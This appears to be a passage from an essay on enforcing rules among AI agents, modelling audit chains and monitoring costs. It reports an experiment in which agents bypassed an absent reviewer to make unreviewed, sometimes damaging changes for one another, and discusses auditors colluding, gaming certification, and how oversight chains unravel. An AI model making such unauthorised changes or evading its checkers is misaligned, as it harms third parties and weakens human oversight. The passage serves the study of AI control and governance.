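Agents can also undermine an institution by helping one another. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents worked on separate tasks in shared software. Each agent could change only the parts it owned, and was supposed to send any other change it needed through a reviewer. The experimenters then made the reviewer unavailable. Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and neither gained by helping.

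In 59 per cent of runs on the main set of tasks, at least one agent nevertheless made an unreviewed change for the other. On tasks taken from real software projects, the figure was 95 per cent. Some tasks were set up so that the obvious change would damage the work of an absent third team. On those tasks, 44 per cent of the favours did such damage, although there was always a harmless way to help.

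These agents showed something like what Sen calls sympathy, but lacked the attachment to rules that should have restrained it. Prevention didn't stop them because the helper had permission to make every change. Deterrence is also hard to apply, because the usual calculation weighs a fine against the violator's gain, and the helper gained nothing.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the wording of the rule in only one model, where it mattered a great deal. An instruction to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks. The agents stopped asking each other directly, but an agent that saw a request addressed to the reviewer still volunteered. An instruction to change only what one's own task required ended the favours completely, and the agents completed their own tasks as well as before. Neither instruction carried a sanction. The first mainly restricted the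 agent asking for help, whereas the second forbade the help itself, even when it would have harmed nobody.

On tasks with traps, penalising agents for harmful favours cut the share of favours that were harmful from 44 to 24 per cent, but the agents helped each other somewhat less. Giving them a report that traced the damage to the change that caused it cut the share to 21 per cent, and they helped each other more. Each test had only 20 runs, so the difference between 24 and 21 means little, but telling well-meaning agents what they had broken seems to have worked about as well as penalising them.

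The agent's disposition also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours on about 29 per cent of tasks, and at most 1.4 per cent of its favours on trap tasks caused harm. Under the same rules, the harmful share was between 25 and 75 per cent for the other three models.

### What it costs to check the checkers

The small language model that checked reports, the reviewer of software changes, and the program that fined colluding firms had no reason to shirk. But a real institution has to pay for checking and make sure the checkers do it.

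Suppose a violation gains an agent 12 tokens and the fine is 60. If auditors examine a fraction q of all acts and always recognise a violation, breaking the rule doesn't pay when 60q ≥ 12, so they must examine at least 20 per cent of acts. If each audit costs 5 tokens, auditing costs at least 1 token per act, even if nobody breaks the rule.

An auditor can save 5 tokens by approving an act without looking at it. If the fine for this is also 60 tokens, somebody must check one in twelve audits (5/60). Those who check the audits can shirk too, so one in twelve of their checks must also be checked, and so on.

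| Level | What it examines | Checks per million acts | Tokens per act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acts | 200,000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Audits at level 1 | 16,667 | 0.083 |
| 3 | Checks at level 2 | 1,389 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Checks at level 3 | 116 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | Checks at level 4 | 10 | 0.00005 |

The series adds up to 12/11, or about 1.09 tokens per act, so policing the enforcers adds only 9 per cent to the cost, however many levels there are. This agrees with Henrich and Boyd's finding that each further stage of punishment costs less than the one before.

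The low total depends on a fine much larger than the cost of an audit. For a gain g, an audit cost c and a fine F, the total per act is gc/(F − c). Alechina and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to collect fines in a system that agents can leave and rejoin under another name. If a violator could lose only a deposit of 20 tokens, auditors would have to examine 60 per cent of acts, and the total would rise to 4 tokens per act. The total rises without limit as the fine falls towards 5 tokens, the cost of an audit. Missed violations also raise the total, since auditors who miss half of them have to examine twice as many acts.

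The more serious problem is that a real institution has a limited number of levels, and nobody checks the top one. Suppose it stops at level 5. Those auditors save 5 tokens on every check they skip and risk nothing, so selfish ones skip them all. The auditors at level 4 then have nothing to fear and stop too, and so on down to the agents the institution was meant to control. A known final round undoes cooperation in a repeated game in the same way. Adding a sixth level would require almost no extra resources, but nobody would check the auditors at that level either.

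One solution is to arrange the auditors in a circle, so that each is checked by another. Three auditors could each review one in twelve of the next auditor's checks, with the third reviewing the first's. The total cost is still about 1.09 tokens per act. But if all three stop checking, nobody fines any of them, so the circle can also settle into doing no auditing at all. The auditors can bring this about deliberately by agreeing to approve one another's work. A circle can sustain honest auditing once it exists, but it can't guarantee that auditing starts or recovers after a collapse.

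Alechina and colleagues prove that when violations are deliberate and auditors are paid only for finding them, no equilibrium can have perfect enforcement. If auditors caught every violation, nobody would commit any. Auditors would then find nothing and stop looking, and agents would benefit from violations again.

Alechina and colleagues show that a designer can still make violations as rare as desired by raising the reward for finding them. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one 1.25, and auditors discard any bad post they find. If they check a fifth of posts, a bad post is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. To keep bad posts to one in a hundred, the designer must pay 100 tokens to whoever finds one, so that a check earns 1 token on average.

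Such a reward would also tempt auditors to invent violations, as Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents did just to remove a rival. Alechina and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an auditor can prove a violation with almost no effort. That assumption may be realistic for a copied photograph but not for a misleading advertisement.

### What obedient agents add

Suppose that nine in ten agents would never break the rule, whatever they stood to gain. If auditors can't tell which agents are obedient, the required audit rate stays at 20 per cent rather than falling to a tenth of that, because each selfish agent still gains 12 tokens from a violation and has to face the same chance of an audit. The total also stays at 1.09 tokens per act.

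The obedient majority affects whether auditing is worth its cost. Without audits, a selfish population would break the rule every time, so preventing each violation costs 1.09 tokens. If only one act in ten would be a violation, preventing each one costs 10.9 tokens. A designer might then reasonably leave the rule unenforced if a violation does less than 10.9 tokens of harm. However, conditional followers may see a few agents break the rule without consequences and begin to do the same.

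The required audit rate falls if every agent gives the norm some weight. If breaking the rule feels as bad to all of them as losing 6 tokens, the expected fine has to offset only the remaining 6 tokens of gain, and auditing 10 per cent of acts is enough. But the rate must be high enough to deter the least committed agent, so one newcomer who doesn't care about the rule raises it back to 20 per cent, unless the auditors know who the newcomer is.

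Auditors could also examine agents less often if someone had certified them as obedient. But henchmen's owners would want the certificate too, because it brings fewer audits. The certifier would have to distinguish agents that are disposed to obey from those that are good at passing tests, and someone would have to monitor the certifier. Frank describes the same difficulty in telling honest people from cheats who blush convincingly.

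Obedient agents are most useful at the top of the chain. An auditor who does the job out of obedience needs no checking, so the levels below no longer unravel. Such an auditor has to make only about 10 checks per million acts at level 5, and about 1,400 at level 3. A society can therefore keep a great many selfish members in order with very few trustworthy ones, provided that it knows who the trustworthy ones are and puts them at the top. Proposals to have trusted AI systems monitor untrusted ones use the same idea, and O'Keefe and colleagues count these proposals among the most promising in AI safety.

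Relying so heavily on a few agents makes any mistake about them more damaging. If the trusted auditor at level 5 turns out to be lazy or loyal to someone else, the chain unravels just as it would with a selfish one. Choosing several auditors helps only if they fail independently, and copies of one model may all misread the same rule in the same way. Besides goodwill, the auditor needs the normative competence to tell what the rule is. The helpful agents in Choudhury and colleagues' study would make poor auditors, because they often skipped the review when a colleague was in difficulty.

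Obedience also limits the damage when enforcement lapses. Suppose the auditing system fails on a day when agents perform 1,000 acts. If all the agents are selfish and notice the failure, there will be 1,000 violations, but if nine in ten are obedient, there will be about 100. Enforcement lapsed in a similar way in the software experiment when the reviewer was absent. Agents told only how to route their requests went on making unreviewed changes for each other, while those told to keep to their own tasks did so.
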